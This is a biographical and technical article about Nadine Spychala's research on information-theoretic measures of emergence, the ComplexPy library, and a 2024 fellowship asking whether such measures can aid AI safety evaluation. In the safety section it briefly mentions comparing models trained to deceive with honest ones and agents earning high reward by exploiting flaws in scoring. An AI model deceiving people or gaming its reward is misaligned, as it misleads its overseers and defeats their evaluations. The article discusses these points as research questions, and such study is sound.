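# Nadine Spychala: measures of emergence, from consciousness science to AI safety

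## Career, posts and research software

Nadine Spychala is a doctoral researcher at the University of Sussex's Centre for Consciousness Science and a research software engineer at King's College London. Their doctorate is on emergence and complexity, and the formulas scientists have proposed to measure them. In 2024 they worked on applying those formulas to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. They did this as a part-time fellow of Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

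A property is emergent when a collection of parts has it but the individual parts do not. The usual example is the shape of a flock of starlings, which changes as the flock flies and which no single bird has. Consciousness may be another example, since a large enough set of neurons in a working brain gives rise to experience but a single neuron does not.

In this research, a system is complex when its parts act independently and the whole also acts as a unit. In the brain, for example, some regions deal mostly with language and others mostly with movement, yet all the neurons together guide the behaviour of one animal. Neither a gas of non-interacting molecules nor a crystal counts as complex, because the gas lacks unity and the crystal lacks independent parts. Complexity therefore describes how the parts relate to one another, while emergence describes how the scale of the parts (the micro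 scale) relates to the scale of the whole (the macro scale).

For a long time people could only discuss emergence in words. More recently, researchers have proposed ways to calculate it from time series, which are records of how each part of a system changes over time. Most of these measures are based on information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. They start from different definitions of emergence, and few people have tested them. It makes sense to try such a measure on simulated systems whose workings are fully known before trusting it on brain recordings. Spychala describes this work on their website as validating measures of complexity and emergence in simulated data "to inform empirical applications".

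### Before the doctorate

Spychala has a background in psychology, and two early papers came out of German research groups in Oldenburg and Bonn. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018), with Spychala as third of seven authors, reviews research on the feeling that a body part is one's own and the feeling of being the author of an action. Much of its evidence comes from the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand and the participant's hidden real hand in time with each other. Most participants start to feel that the fake hand is theirs.

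A second paper, with Spychala as first author, tried to put the illusion to clinical use. Some stroke patients with a weakened hand train by imagining that they move it, while a computer reads their brain activity and shows them how well they are doing, typically with a bar or a ball on a screen. In *Exploring Self-Paced Embodiable Neurofeedback for Post-stroke Motor Rehabilitation*, Spychala, Debener and colleagues (2020) replaced the on-screen display with a robotic hand that lay next to the participant's own hidden hand. A cap with 24 electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Participants first spent twelve minutes imagining movements on cue. The team used those recordings to train three classifiers, programs that estimate which of two states a signal comes from. One distinguished closing the hand from opening it, another closing from resting,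 and the third opening from resting. Participants then chose when to imagine a movement, and the robotic hand moved whenever the classifiers detected one.

Nine stroke patients and nine healthy people of matching age and sex took part. Most came to experience the robotic hand as part of their body. Most also gained some control over it, but nobody gained a high level, and the patients did about as well as the healthy group. Contrary to the reasoning behind the design, people who felt more strongly that the hand was theirs did not control it significantly better. With only eighteen participants, that null result is weak evidence either way, a limitation noted in the paper.

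Spychala designed the experiment with Niclas Braun, analysed the data with Edith Bongartz, and put the analysis scripts on a public GitHub account. The equipment ran on MATLAB, a commercial programming environment common in neuroscience. Spychala later had a lot of trouble with MATLAB.

Spychala also reports having studied "information integration in variational inference" before the doctorate, and still doing so, but gives no dates or results. Variational inference methods replace a probability distribution that is too hard to compute with a simpler one that is as close to it as possible. Judging by its name alone, this work is closer to the doctorate than the work on the robotic hand is, since several measures in consciousness science are meant to quantify how far a system integrates information. Spychala has also worked as a research data scientist in medical education, a psychologist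 for unaccompanied refugee minors and a teacher of German to refugees, but gives no dates for these jobs.

### Sussex, the fellowship and King's

Spychala was a doctoral researcher at Sussex by October 2022, when they ran a one-day online symposium with two fellow students, Tomasz Korbak and Federico Micheli. Spychala's website lists Spychala as the main organiser. According to the University of Sussex's *Rethinking Computational Approaches to the Mind* (2022), the event addressed what the various computational approaches to the mind amount to, whether they complement or contradict each other, and what could bring progress. The six speakers disagreed about the premises. Joseph Lizier presented tools for tracking how a complex system stores, transfers and modifies information, while Romain Brette argued that it is wrong to treat all behaviour as computation. Jessica Flack spoke about how micro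 and macro scales relate in nature, which is close to Spychala's subject, and Melanie Mitchell spoke about why AI had proved harder than its researchers expected.

The symposium programme also briefly describes Spychala's doctorate as a test of measures "in both simulated and empirical data". Later descriptions on their website and in their institutional profiles mention only simulated systems, with results meant to inform empirical research. The project may have narrowed, or only the wording may have changed.

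In December 2022 the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that promotes better research software, chose Spychala as one of its fellows for 2023. Ainsworth (2022) reports in *Announcing the 2023 Software Sustainability Institute Fellows* that the institute selected 18 fellows and six international fellows from more than 60 applications. Spychala applied for practical reasons. In the institute's undated profile, *Nadine Spychala*, they write that writing code is a large part of the doctorate and that obstacles with software had damaged their productivity "tremendously". For their fellowship project, they planned to offer software development training to their research communities.

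The main product was a 90-minute tutorial, held in person and online at the Artificial Life conference in Sapporo, Japan, on 24 July 2023. Spychala developed it and taught it with Rousslan Dossa. *Collaborative Research Software Engineering in Python* (Spychala, 2023) starts from the complaint that the code behind scientific results is often unavailable, unusable or impossible to follow. Other researchers then repeat the work, and errors survive because nobody can check for them. Spychala puts much of the blame on incentives. Universities reward individuals for the number of their papers and the prestige of the journals, but not for the time it takes to write and share careful code.

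The tutorial condensed a longer course from the Carpentries Incubator, a collection of community-written teaching material, and added some new content. Most of it dealt with testing and software design. Participants learned to write unit tests (short programs that check whether one piece of code gives the right answer for a known input), to run those tests automatically after every change, and to package code so that others can install it. Spychala called these skills "intermediate" because of the difficulty that arises when other people have to work on the code or reuse it. Some participants had probably written much more complicated programs than the ones in the exercises. Dossa and Spychala taught a modified version of the material at the company Araya, in *Collaborative Research Software Engineering @ Araya Inc*.

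Spychala joined a newly established central team of research software engineers at King's College London, according to the staff profile *Nadine Spychala*. They write research software and help with the team's training, and the profile also lists a strong interest in AI safety. Their starting date is not public. The team began in October 2022, when James Graham arrived to build it, according to the college's *James Graham*. The list of institutions in Ainsworth's announcement two months later includes Sussex but not King's, which suggests, but does not prove, that Spychala started in 2023 or later.

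King's listed Spychala as a research software engineer in November 2025. Spychala's own website still gave that post in March 2026 and also described them as a "final-stage" doctoral researcher. In June 2026 the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science's *People* page still listed Spychala among its PhD students in Informatics. These profiles are undated and may be out of date, but both the website and the Sussex page indicate that the doctorate was unfinished in the first half of 2026.

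### Ties to Seth, Barrett, Rosas and Mediano

The names Anil Seth, Adam Barrett, Fernando Rosas and Pedro Mediano appear often in writing about measures of emergence. Spychala's documented links to them don't amount to close collaboration with all four.

Seth directs the Sussex centre, Barrett is one of its deputy directors and Rosas is a lecturer there. All three belong to Informatics, as Spychala does. Barrett's interests are the closest to Spychala's doctorate. In *Dr Adam B. Barrett*, Barrett describes research on the mathematical properties of measures of complexity, emergence and information integration. Barrett is therefore a plausible supervisor, but the centre's list of students does not include supervisors. Of the symposium's three organisers, the programme lists Korbak as working with Seth and Micheli as supervised by Seth, but it gives no corresponding name for Spychala. Seth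 and Jamie Ward directed the doctoral programme that hosted the symposium. Spychala's website and the profiles at King's and the Software Sustainability Institute do not mention supervision either.

The same sources mention no joint publication with any of the four, and neither of the papers from Spychala's time in Germany has a Sussex co-author.

Rosas and Spychala also overlap at PIBBSS, where Spychala held the 2024 fellowship. *Fernando Rosas*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Rosas as part of PIBBSS. PIBBSS does not name Spychala's mentor in its retrospective on that year, so the overlap is no evidence that the two worked together.

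Mediano is not on the Sussex list, and the connection to Spychala is through published work. Spychala's software calculates whole-parts emergence, and its users are asked to cite the paper behind it, "Reconciling emergences", which is listed on the *Complexity theory* page of Mediano's website. Spychala could have implemented the published method without contacting the people who devised it, so the software does not establish a collaboration. The record shows that Spychala collaborated with Braun, Bongartz and their co-authors in Germany, with Korbak and Micheli on the symposium, and with Dossa on the tutorial.

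### ComplexPy

That software is ComplexPy, a library (a collection of ready-made functions) for the programming language Python. It grew out of a practical problem during Spychala's doctorate. Researchers who propose a measure of emergence often publish code for it, but the code is spread across separate repositories and written in different programming languages, and some of it needs MATLAB, which requires a paid licence. To check whether two measures agree, a scientist must get both programs running and give them the same data under the same conditions. If the results differ, the cause may be the measures themselves or the way the programs were set up and run.

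Spychala began to tackle this with help from Open Life Science, which mentors people setting up open research projects. Spychala later became a mentor in its Open Seeds programme. In a March 2022 account published by Open Life Science, Spychala explains that anyone else who wanted to compare these measures would have to put in the same long effort, so it was better to do it once, in the open, and let others join in.

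The library's central function takes a list of models, a list of measures and the settings for each, and runs every combination. A model here is a procedure for generating time series or loading existing ones. For example, two simulated models, each run with ten different strengths of connection between the parts, produce 20 sets of data. A single call that applies two measures to each set returns 40 results, or 120 if each measure has three settings. Every result goes into one table with the settings that produced it, so the user can later select, say, all the cases with weak connections and plot them.

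This is modest engineering, but it addresses a weakness in the field. When different groups test different measures on different systems, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the measures or the systems. Running every measure on every dataset removes that doubt. It does not show which measure is right, because the measures rest on different definitions of emergence and two of them can give different results without either being wrong.

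The code for the first measure was in MATLAB, and Spychala tried to run it from Python through oct2py, a tool that passes MATLAB functions to Octave, a free program that understands most of the same language. In the Open Life Science account they describe a "battle" of about three months that succeeded only after "a few hacky interventions". Their mentor and the other code reviewers all urged them to rewrite the MATLAB functions in Python as a long-term solution. Spychala agreed but put it off, because it was a large job and the workaround let the rest of the project move forward. In March 2022 the library had one working measure and the beginnings of some tests. Over the following year, Spychala planned to add measures, rewrite the MATLAB functions, produce teaching material and release a first version.

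ComplexPy is public under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. It has an installation guide, a beginner's guide, and pages on the theory and the architecture. It can calculate whole-parts emergence with either standard information theory or a newer technique that splits information into finer pieces. The repository's suggested citation is dated 2025.

The code has not yet been rewritten, and in one respect it depends more on MATLAB than before. ComplexPy now calls MATLAB directly, so users need a licensed copy from the second half of 2023 or later and a matching version of the software that connects the two. Removing MATLAB altogether is a listed goal, and moving the code to Python is the first job listed for volunteers. The library still has no numbered release, so anyone who cites it has to give the exact state of the code they used or the date they downloaded it.

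Much of the original idea is still to be built. Spychala wants to add two more measures of emergence, dynamical independence and G-emergence, which start from other definitions. New models would include networks of eight parts and Kuramoto oscillators, a standard simulation in which many units, each with its own rhythm, influence one another and tend to synchronise. ComplexPy is currently a tool for studying emergence, but measures of complexity are also planned, along with loaders for real-world data and thorough tests of the kind taught in the Sapporo tutorial.

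## Testing measures of emergence on simulated systems

Spychala's doctorate examines whether measures of emergence and complexity work on simulated data. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules that govern each part, can strengthen or cut the links between parts, and can see whether the measure changes as its definition implies. This can expose a measure that misses what it is meant to detect. A brain recording alone can't show whether a measure works, because nobody knows how much emergence the brain contains.

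No paper or thesis with Spychala's own results appears to be public. The findings below are other researchers' work on the same question.

### Integrated information and its proxies

Consciousness researchers want these measures because every experience is a single whole and also one of a vast number of possible experiences. In the late 1990s Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain activity behind experience should have the same two properties, with parts that do different things and a whole that acts together. Tononi's integrated information theory, from 2004, goes much further and offers a formula for the quantity and quality of consciousness in any physical system. The quantity is integrated information (Φ), which is roughly how much more you can learn about the system's past and future from its present state as a whole than from its parts taken separately.

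*Integrated information theory* (2026), by Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues including Seth, Rosas and Mediano, gives a mixed assessment of the theory. They credit it with inspiring a useful test, in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied its electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and clinicians have used the test with brain-injured patients. But other theories of consciousness can also explain these results.

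Their main objection is that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. The formula needs the probability of each possible next state given only the present one. In the usual models of the brain, what happens next also depends on earlier states, so the formula has no unique answer. Nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system. Researchers compute proxies from brain data instead, and Barrett and colleagues object to calling these approximations. An approximation has a limit on its error, whereas a proxy only tends to correlate with the thing of interest, as a country's GDP does with its standard of living. Because one proxy can rise while another falls, the group wants researchers to validate them on models.

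The closest precedent for Spychala's project is *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018), which compares these proxies. It tests five measures of integrated information and a related measure called causal density. All six build on information theory, and most use mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing another. Knowing the result of a fair coin toss gives you 1 bit of information about a copy of that result and none about a separate toss.

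In the simulated networks, each node's next value was a weighted sum of the nodes' current values plus random noise. The researchers varied the strength of the links and how much of the noise the nodes shared. Stronger links should raise a measure of complexity, because they make the network act more as a unit. Shared noise should lower it, because it makes the nodes alike and so less independent. Only three of the six measures met both expectations in the simplest network, which had two nodes.

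| Measure | What it quantifies | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum integrated information | Information lost by splitting the system | Erratic, and negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Integrated stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Mostly follows shared noise |
| Geometric integrated information | Distance from the closest model with disconnected parts | Mostly follows link strength |
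| Integrated synergy | Predictive information available only from the parts jointly | Meets both expectations |
| Decoder-based integrated information | Accuracy lost in reconstructing the past after a split | Meets both expectations |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs of parts | Meets both expectations |

The team also compared six ways of wiring eight nodes. The fully connected network ranked last on every measure, and a one-way ring ranked first on four of the six measures, although network theorists would not usually call a ring complex. No two measures agreed in every analysis. Mediano and colleagues recommended further work on the three measures that met both expectations. However, they had tested only linear networks with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, and real data, such as the firing of neurons, often look different.

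### Whole-parts emergence

The measure that ComplexPy already calculates, whole-parts emergence (Ψ), also subtracts the parts from the whole. To see how this can go wrong, it helps to distinguish redundancy from synergy. Redundancy is information that several parts each carry separately, like two clocks that show the same time. Synergy is information that several parts carry only jointly. For example, if you toss two coins, you have no idea whether they match until you have looked at both.

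Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, call a macro variable causally emergent if it tells you something about the system's future that no single part tells you. They proved that a system has such a variable if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future. Calculating that synergy directly is impractical in large systems, because the number of ways in which parts can share information grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Ψ is a shortcut:

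Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the macro variable, Xⱼ is part number j, t is the current time step and I is mutual information. The first term is the information that the present value of V provides about its next value. The sum adds up the information that each part, on its own, provides about that next value. The calculation uses only pairs of variables, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parts.

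A simple version of an example in the 2020 paper has two random bits. At each step the computer replaces both bits at random but keeps their parity, meaning whether their sum is odd or even. If the bits are 0 and 1, the next pair is either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The computer starts the system many times from random states, with V as the parity. The present parity gives 1 bit of information about the next parity, and either bit alone gives none. Ψ is therefore 1 − (0 + 0) = 1, and the test detects emergence.

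Now suppose each part also has an extra bit, identical in both parts, which is set at random at the start of a run and then never changes. Let V be this shared bit together with the parity. Knowing V gives you 2 bits of information about its next value. Knowing either part alone gives you 1 bit, the shared one. Ψ is therefore 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, so the test detects nothing. Yet the parity still persists, and you need both parts to know it, so the system contains as much synergy as before. The formula subtracted the shared bit twice, although V contains it only once. With ten parts that all hold the shared bit, Ψ would be 2 − 10 = −8.

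A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient but not necessary for causal emergence, so a zero or negative value is inconclusive. This is a serious limitation for brain research, since nearby electrodes often pick up much of the same activity.

The same problem appeared when Rosas and colleagues tried the measure on a well-known simulation of flocking. Ten simulated birds fly towards the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest bird. The macro variable was the centre of the flock. Ψ was above zero only when avoidance was moderate. When avoidance was strong, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, the birds circled a steady centre that was easy to predict, but each bird's position also gave a lot of information about where the centre would be. These overlapping contributions added up to more than the first term, so Ψ fell below zero.

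Rosas and colleagues also got a positive result from brain recordings of macaques reaching for objects. They used 64 electrodes on the surface of the brain, and their macro variable was the wrist position estimated from all the electrodes. Ψ was above zero for predictions up to about a fifth of a second ahead. They describe this as a proof of concept. Unlike in the two-bit example, nobody knows independently what the right answer is.

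### Splitting information into pieces

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) deals with double counting by separating the kinds of information before adding anything up. In a system of two parts, a piece of information can be redundant, unique to one part, unique to the other, or synergistic. It can then take any of these four forms at the next step, which gives 16 combinations. In the two-bit system, all the information is synergistic before and after the step. The extra shared bit adds 1 bit that is redundant before and after, which no longer cancels out the synergistic information.

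Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, used the method to explain that whole-minus-sum integrated information can be negative because it too subtracts redundant information too many times. They added the excess back and compared the two versions on a simulation of the whole human brain. As they strengthened the links between brain regions, the original measure fell sharply below zero near the strength at which the simulation best matches recordings from awake people. The corrected version peaked there, which fits the idea that a conscious brain is highly integrated.

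ΦID also distinguishes systems that have the same whole-minus-sum integrated information. This measure is 1 bit both for the system with persistent parity and for a system in which one part copies its state to the other. The information stays spread across both parts in the first system but moves from one part to the other in the second.

ΦID provides only 15 equations for the 16 unknown amounts, so the user has to supply a rule for what counts as redundant. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) wrote in an earlier version of the work, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, that researchers had not agreed on a best rule, and they called for thorough comparisons in simulated systems. They used one rule for their main results in 2021 and another in 2025, and each time checked that the main findings held under the alternative. Across 1,053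 datasets from biology, physics, society and simulations, the corrected integrated information under one rule correlated at 0.95 with that under the other. The choice of rule may therefore matter little for ranking systems. But two rules can agree and both be wrong, and a simulation of random walkers gives a reason to worry about the one used in 2025.

### Macro variables with their own laws

That simulation is also relevant to dynamical independence, one of the measures that Spychala wants to add to ComplexPy. Lionel Barnett and Seth proposed it in 2021. A macro variable is dynamically independent if it evolves by its own laws, meaning that once you know its history, looking at the individual parts does not help you predict its next value.

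Dynamical independence can disagree with Ψ in either direction. The shared bit and the parity together are dynamically independent, although Ψ is zero. The shared bit alone is also dynamically independent, although it involves no synergy. The opposite happens if the original two-bit system gains a third part that reverses the parity at random, once every ten steps on average. Ψ is still about 0.53, because the present parity still predicts the next one well and no single part helps predict it. But the parity is no longer dynamically independent, because you could tell when a reversal is coming by looking at the third part.

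*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) studies a system simple enough to solve largely with pen and paper. Walkers move at random along a line, and springs connect each walker to its neighbours. The macro variable is the walkers' average position. Each spring pulls its two walkers equally hard in opposite directions, so the springs don't affect the average. The average therefore moves like a single free walker and is dynamically independent, whether or not the walkers interact.

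In a large group, Ψ was above zero even without springs, and it was smaller with them. By the team's formula, Ψ for predicting the third time step from the second is about 0.31 bits without springs and about 0.22 with weak ones. This seems the opposite of what we should see if emergence comes from interaction. The average predicts itself equally well in both cases, but Ψ also subtracts how well individual walkers predict the average. Without springs, a single walker predicts it poorly, because the positions of all the others are unknown. Springs make the walkers move more alike, so each one predicts the average better and the formula subtracts more.

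Liardi and colleagues conclude that the sign of Ψ can show that a macro variable is emergent, or at least autonomous, but that its size should not be used as a measure of how much emergence there is. This affects any study that compares Ψ between states such as sleep and wakefulness, because a higher value in one state could mean that the system's parts are less connected in that state.

Other measures also gave unexpected results. With two walkers, integrated information rose as the spring got stronger over short time spans, as expected, but fell over longer ones. It also fell with spring strength when the researchers replaced one walker with the average position. Real recordings can easily mix scales in this way, since a single electrode may pick up the combined activity of many neurons. The share of synergy fell with a stronger spring too, and rose only when the researchers started the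 walkers from randomised positions, which removed the similarity that the spring had already produced. The researchers don't know how far these lessons apply to other systems.

Minimum mutual information, the redundancy rule that Mediano and colleagues used in 2025, also gives an odd result for the walkers. The rule counts as redundant the smallest amount of information that any one part provides about the target. For two identical, unconnected walkers, it therefore classes half of the information as redundant and half as synergistic.

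### Better estimates for large systems

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) compromise between the quick formula for Ψ and a full decomposition. They start with Ψ and add back the redundancy in stages. The first stage restores information that all n parts share. Ψ subtracts this information n times, so the correction adds it back n − 1 times. In the example with the shared bit, this raises Ψ from 0 to 1, the right answer. Later stages correct for information shared by smaller groups, but take more computation.

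They tested the correction on the flocking simulation, with ten birds and 20 runs per setting, and on published recordings of ten Japanese sweetfish in a tank. The macro variable was again the centre of the group. The table shows averages.

| Group | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
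| Simulated birds, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Real fish, six recordings | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction changed the result for the tightly circling birds and the fish from no detected emergence to clearly positive, which is what Sas and colleagues expected from watching them move. With every stage of the correction applied, the circling birds scored higher than the moderate flock, which had scored highest before. The team had not expected this and wants to test more settings before drawing firm conclusions.

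The positive results are weaker evidence than they look, however. The first correction can only raise the score, and the team used minimum mutual information as its redundancy rule. If each of the n parts carries the same amount of information, p, about the next value of V, then Ψ subtracts np and the correction adds back (n − 1)p. The corrected score is therefore how well V predicts itself minus how well one part predicts V. The average position of many unconnected walkers would easily score above zero. For the fish, a positive score means roughly that the centre of the school predicts its own movement better than any single fish does. That is probably true of the centre of almost any large group, whether or not its members coordinate. The study did not include a flock whose birds ignored one another completely, which would have been a useful control.

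## The 2024 fellowship project on emergence and AI safety

In the summer of 2024, as a PIBBSS fellow, Spychala asked whether measures of emergence, developed largely to study brains, could help make AI systems safer. Most PIBBSS fellows are at doctoral level or above, and each works with a mentor from AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what people intend. The 2024 fellowship ran for three months, between June and September, at LISA, an AI safety office in London. It opened with a retreat and closed with an online symposium. In its retrospective, PIBBSS lists twelve fellows and marks only Spychala as part-time, but does not say whether Spychala worked in London.

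PIBBSS describes Spychala's project, "Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence for AI safety", as a preliminary investigation of using information-theoretic measures of emergence in safety evaluation, which means testing whether an AI system is dangerous. The organisers list emergence measures among the areas of theory in which that year's research did especially well, although Spychala's project is not one of their six highlights. The closest project in subject was probably Magdalena Wache's, on the mathematics of cause and effect between levels of abstraction.

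Spychala presented the work online on 12 September 2024. The PIBBSS symposium programme lists a 30-minute slot, including questions, at 17:00 GMT. Spychala's website links to a recording, but no transcript, paper or forum post by Spychala about the project appears to be public. The title and the organisers' one-sentence description state the project's question without indicating which AI systems Spychala had in mind or whether the investigation left them hopeful, so the analysis that follows should not be taken as Spychala's view.

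### Two meanings of emergence

AI researchers often use the word "emergence" differently. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text, and they have improved partly because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes this definition and argues for a stricter one, which applies the word only when a model succeeds at a task and has also formed a new, coarser internal representation that goes with the success.

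Sudden abilities matter for safety because a developer might not expect a new model to be able to, say, break into computers. But some of the jumps may come from the way researchers score the models, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its errors are independent. As its accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model improved steadily.

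Causal emergence, by contrast, compares a whole with its parts inside one system. A measure of it may not detect an ability that appears as models get larger, because that is a difference between systems. The two random bits with a persistent parity, for example, show causal emergence but have no real abilities. A larger model might also start to pass a test because one of its components got better, without any increase in synergy. Causal emergence and new abilities could still rise together, but it would take experiments to show that.

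Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend the formal sense partly because it does not depend on how performance is scored. They acknowledge that it still depends on several other choices.

### From a formula to a safety test

Anyone who applies such a measure to an AI system must first decide what the parts are. In a language model, they could be artificial neurons, whole layers, or attention heads (components that draw in information from earlier in the text). In a group of AI agents, each agent could be a part. The theory doesn't specify which parts to use, and the choice can change the result. In the two-bit system, Ψ is 1 if each bit counts as a part. If the pair counts as a single part, that part predicts the next parity perfectly and Ψ is 1 − 1 = 0. Riedl and Rosas therefore advise researchers to repeat their analysis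 with different parts.

The next task is to record the parts over time. In a language model, this can mean from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next, from layer to layer as the model processes each token, or over the months of training. The recording also has to be compact, because an attention head outputs a long list of numbers. But a researcher who keeps only the overall size of those numbers will miss any change in content that leaves the size the same.

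Choosing a macro variable is harder still. The centre is an obvious choice for a flock, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model's tendency to deceive, or whether there is one. One option is to learn the variable from data, using a method that McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues introduced in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (2024). The method recovered the right amount of emergence in artificial data where the answer was known, and a modified version worked on recordings of primate brain activity. The paper doesn't test the capability or safety of an AI system. For safety work, the most emergent variable in a language model might also be irrelevant, such as the rhythm of its punctuation.

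Estimating the information raises the same problems as in simulations, but on a larger scale. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more parts, and even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. Researchers can examine the heads in pairs, but then they miss any information that only three or more heads carry jointly. Small samples also make variables look more closely related than they are. Researchers calculate synergy by subtracting several estimates from one another, so the errors accumulate. The usual precaution is to shuffle the data, which destroys the real relationships, and check that the original data give a higher value.

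Finally, the measure has to track something relevant to safety. Testing this requires systems whose behaviour is already known, such as models that researchers have trained to deceive and otherwise similar models that are honest. The measure should separate the two groups better than simpler checks do. Capability could easily confound the result. If more capable models have more synergy and are also better at deceiving, the measure may add nothing to an ordinary test of ability.

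Riedl and Rosas rank evidence about synergy on a scale that runs from detecting it, through locating it and showing what it causes, to controlling it and making predictions. A study could reach the top of this scale without involving a safety outcome. The UK AI Security Institute has supported Rosas's work, but the paper's five conjectures for future research deal with matters such as why models do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages, and none is about deception or loss of control. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) proposes a different measure, based on how strongly causes and effects are linked at each scale. It mentions AI safety as a possible use but does not test that use.

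### Small networks that learn to predict

The most thorough experiments so far are on networks far simpler than a language model. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), including Seth and Mediano, studied reservoir computers, whose internal connections are fixed. Training adjusts only how the network's activity turns into an output. The networks had to forecast six chaotic systems, and the forecast was the macro variable for Ψ.

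The team evolved ten populations of 100 networks over 3,000 generations, each time keeping and varying the settings that worked best. Ψ rose when they selected for accurate forecasts, and forecasts became more accurate when they selected for high Ψ, apart from some brief spikes in error. They also tested 4,000 networks with random settings. Forecasts with a positive Ψ were usually successful, with a median probability of success above 0.8. In four of the six chaotic systems, forecasts without a positive Ψ usually failed, but in the other two, some networks did well without it.

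Part of this link may come from the choice of macro variable. A good forecast of a smoothly changing system also changes smoothly, so it predicts its own next value well. That can't be the whole explanation, because individual neurons also came to carry less information about the forecast as the networks improved. The team also selected some networks for emergence on one chaotic system and tested them on the others. This occasionally gave better forecasts than selecting for accuracy, but not reliably. All of these results concern capability.

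In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) added a narrow trainable layer to a reservoir of 500 neurons. They trained the network on three systems and tested it on three others. Without the narrow layer, the network learned its training data but failed on new systems. When the network had this layer, prediction error fell steadily during training, while Ψ first fell and then rose to its maximum. Ψ followed a similar path in recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

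A measure that changes direction while the error curve looks normal could be useful to someone monitoring a model's training. However, Rajpal and Goodman compare the size of Ψ between networks even when it is negative, which Liardi and colleagues warn against based on their work with random walkers. Rajpal and Goodman partly answer this worry by analysing the two terms of the formula separately. Error was lower when the macro variable predicted itself well and, for a given level of self-prediction, when single neurons predicted it poorly. This study is also about capability, specifically the ability to cope with unfamiliar data.

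*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) is less closely related to AI safety than its title suggests, because it uses "alignment" to mean that a measure of emergence changes in step with an agent's reward. The agents learned by trial and error in six simulated environments, with tasks ranging from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft. Pigozzi and Levin applied ΦID to the agents' internal activity in 50,400 episodes.

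Emergence in the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure, such as entropy. It did worse than all the standard measures combined in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding emergence to the standard measures improved the prediction in three of the six environments. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers split 64 internal variables into two groups and averaged each group, which could hide a lot of synergy. We would learn little about an agent's safety even from a perfect forecast of its reward, because an agent can earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

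### Inside language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, including Rosas and Mediano, used ΦID on four families of language models: Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite. The models answered prompts on grammar, arithmetic, common sense and other topics. For each of 100 tokens in an answer, the team recorded the overall size of every attention head's output. For the DeepSeek model, they used its "experts" instead, blocks that the model switches on selectively. They then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads or experts.

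Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. This pattern resembles the human brain, where redundancy is highest in regions that handle the senses and movement. In another model, Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

The team then found that switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than switching heads off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also hurt the models' performance in mathematics more than adding it to random or redundant heads. The team also trained only half of the heads in a small mathematical model. With reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, and much better results than training the redundant half. When the model learned from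 worked examples instead, the choice of half made no significant difference.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so the comparison does not separate the effects of synergy and position. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help. The team measured only performance and changes in output, not safety.

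Two other studies decompose different quantities. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that triples of attention heads in early layers were redundant on balance in all three models it covers, which fits the pattern above. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines ten heads in GPT-2 that help it choose which of two names completes a sentence. Disabling a head is a common way to find out what it does. Three of the ten heads seemed almost irrelevant in that test, but contributed substantially in combination with others.

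That result is about capability, but it also matters for safety, because an inspector who checks components one at a time could overlook some that matter for a dangerous behaviour. It is not evidence of causal emergence, though, since the synergy is in the effects of disabling heads, and the study does not test whether a macro variable predicts the model's future.

### Groups of AI agents

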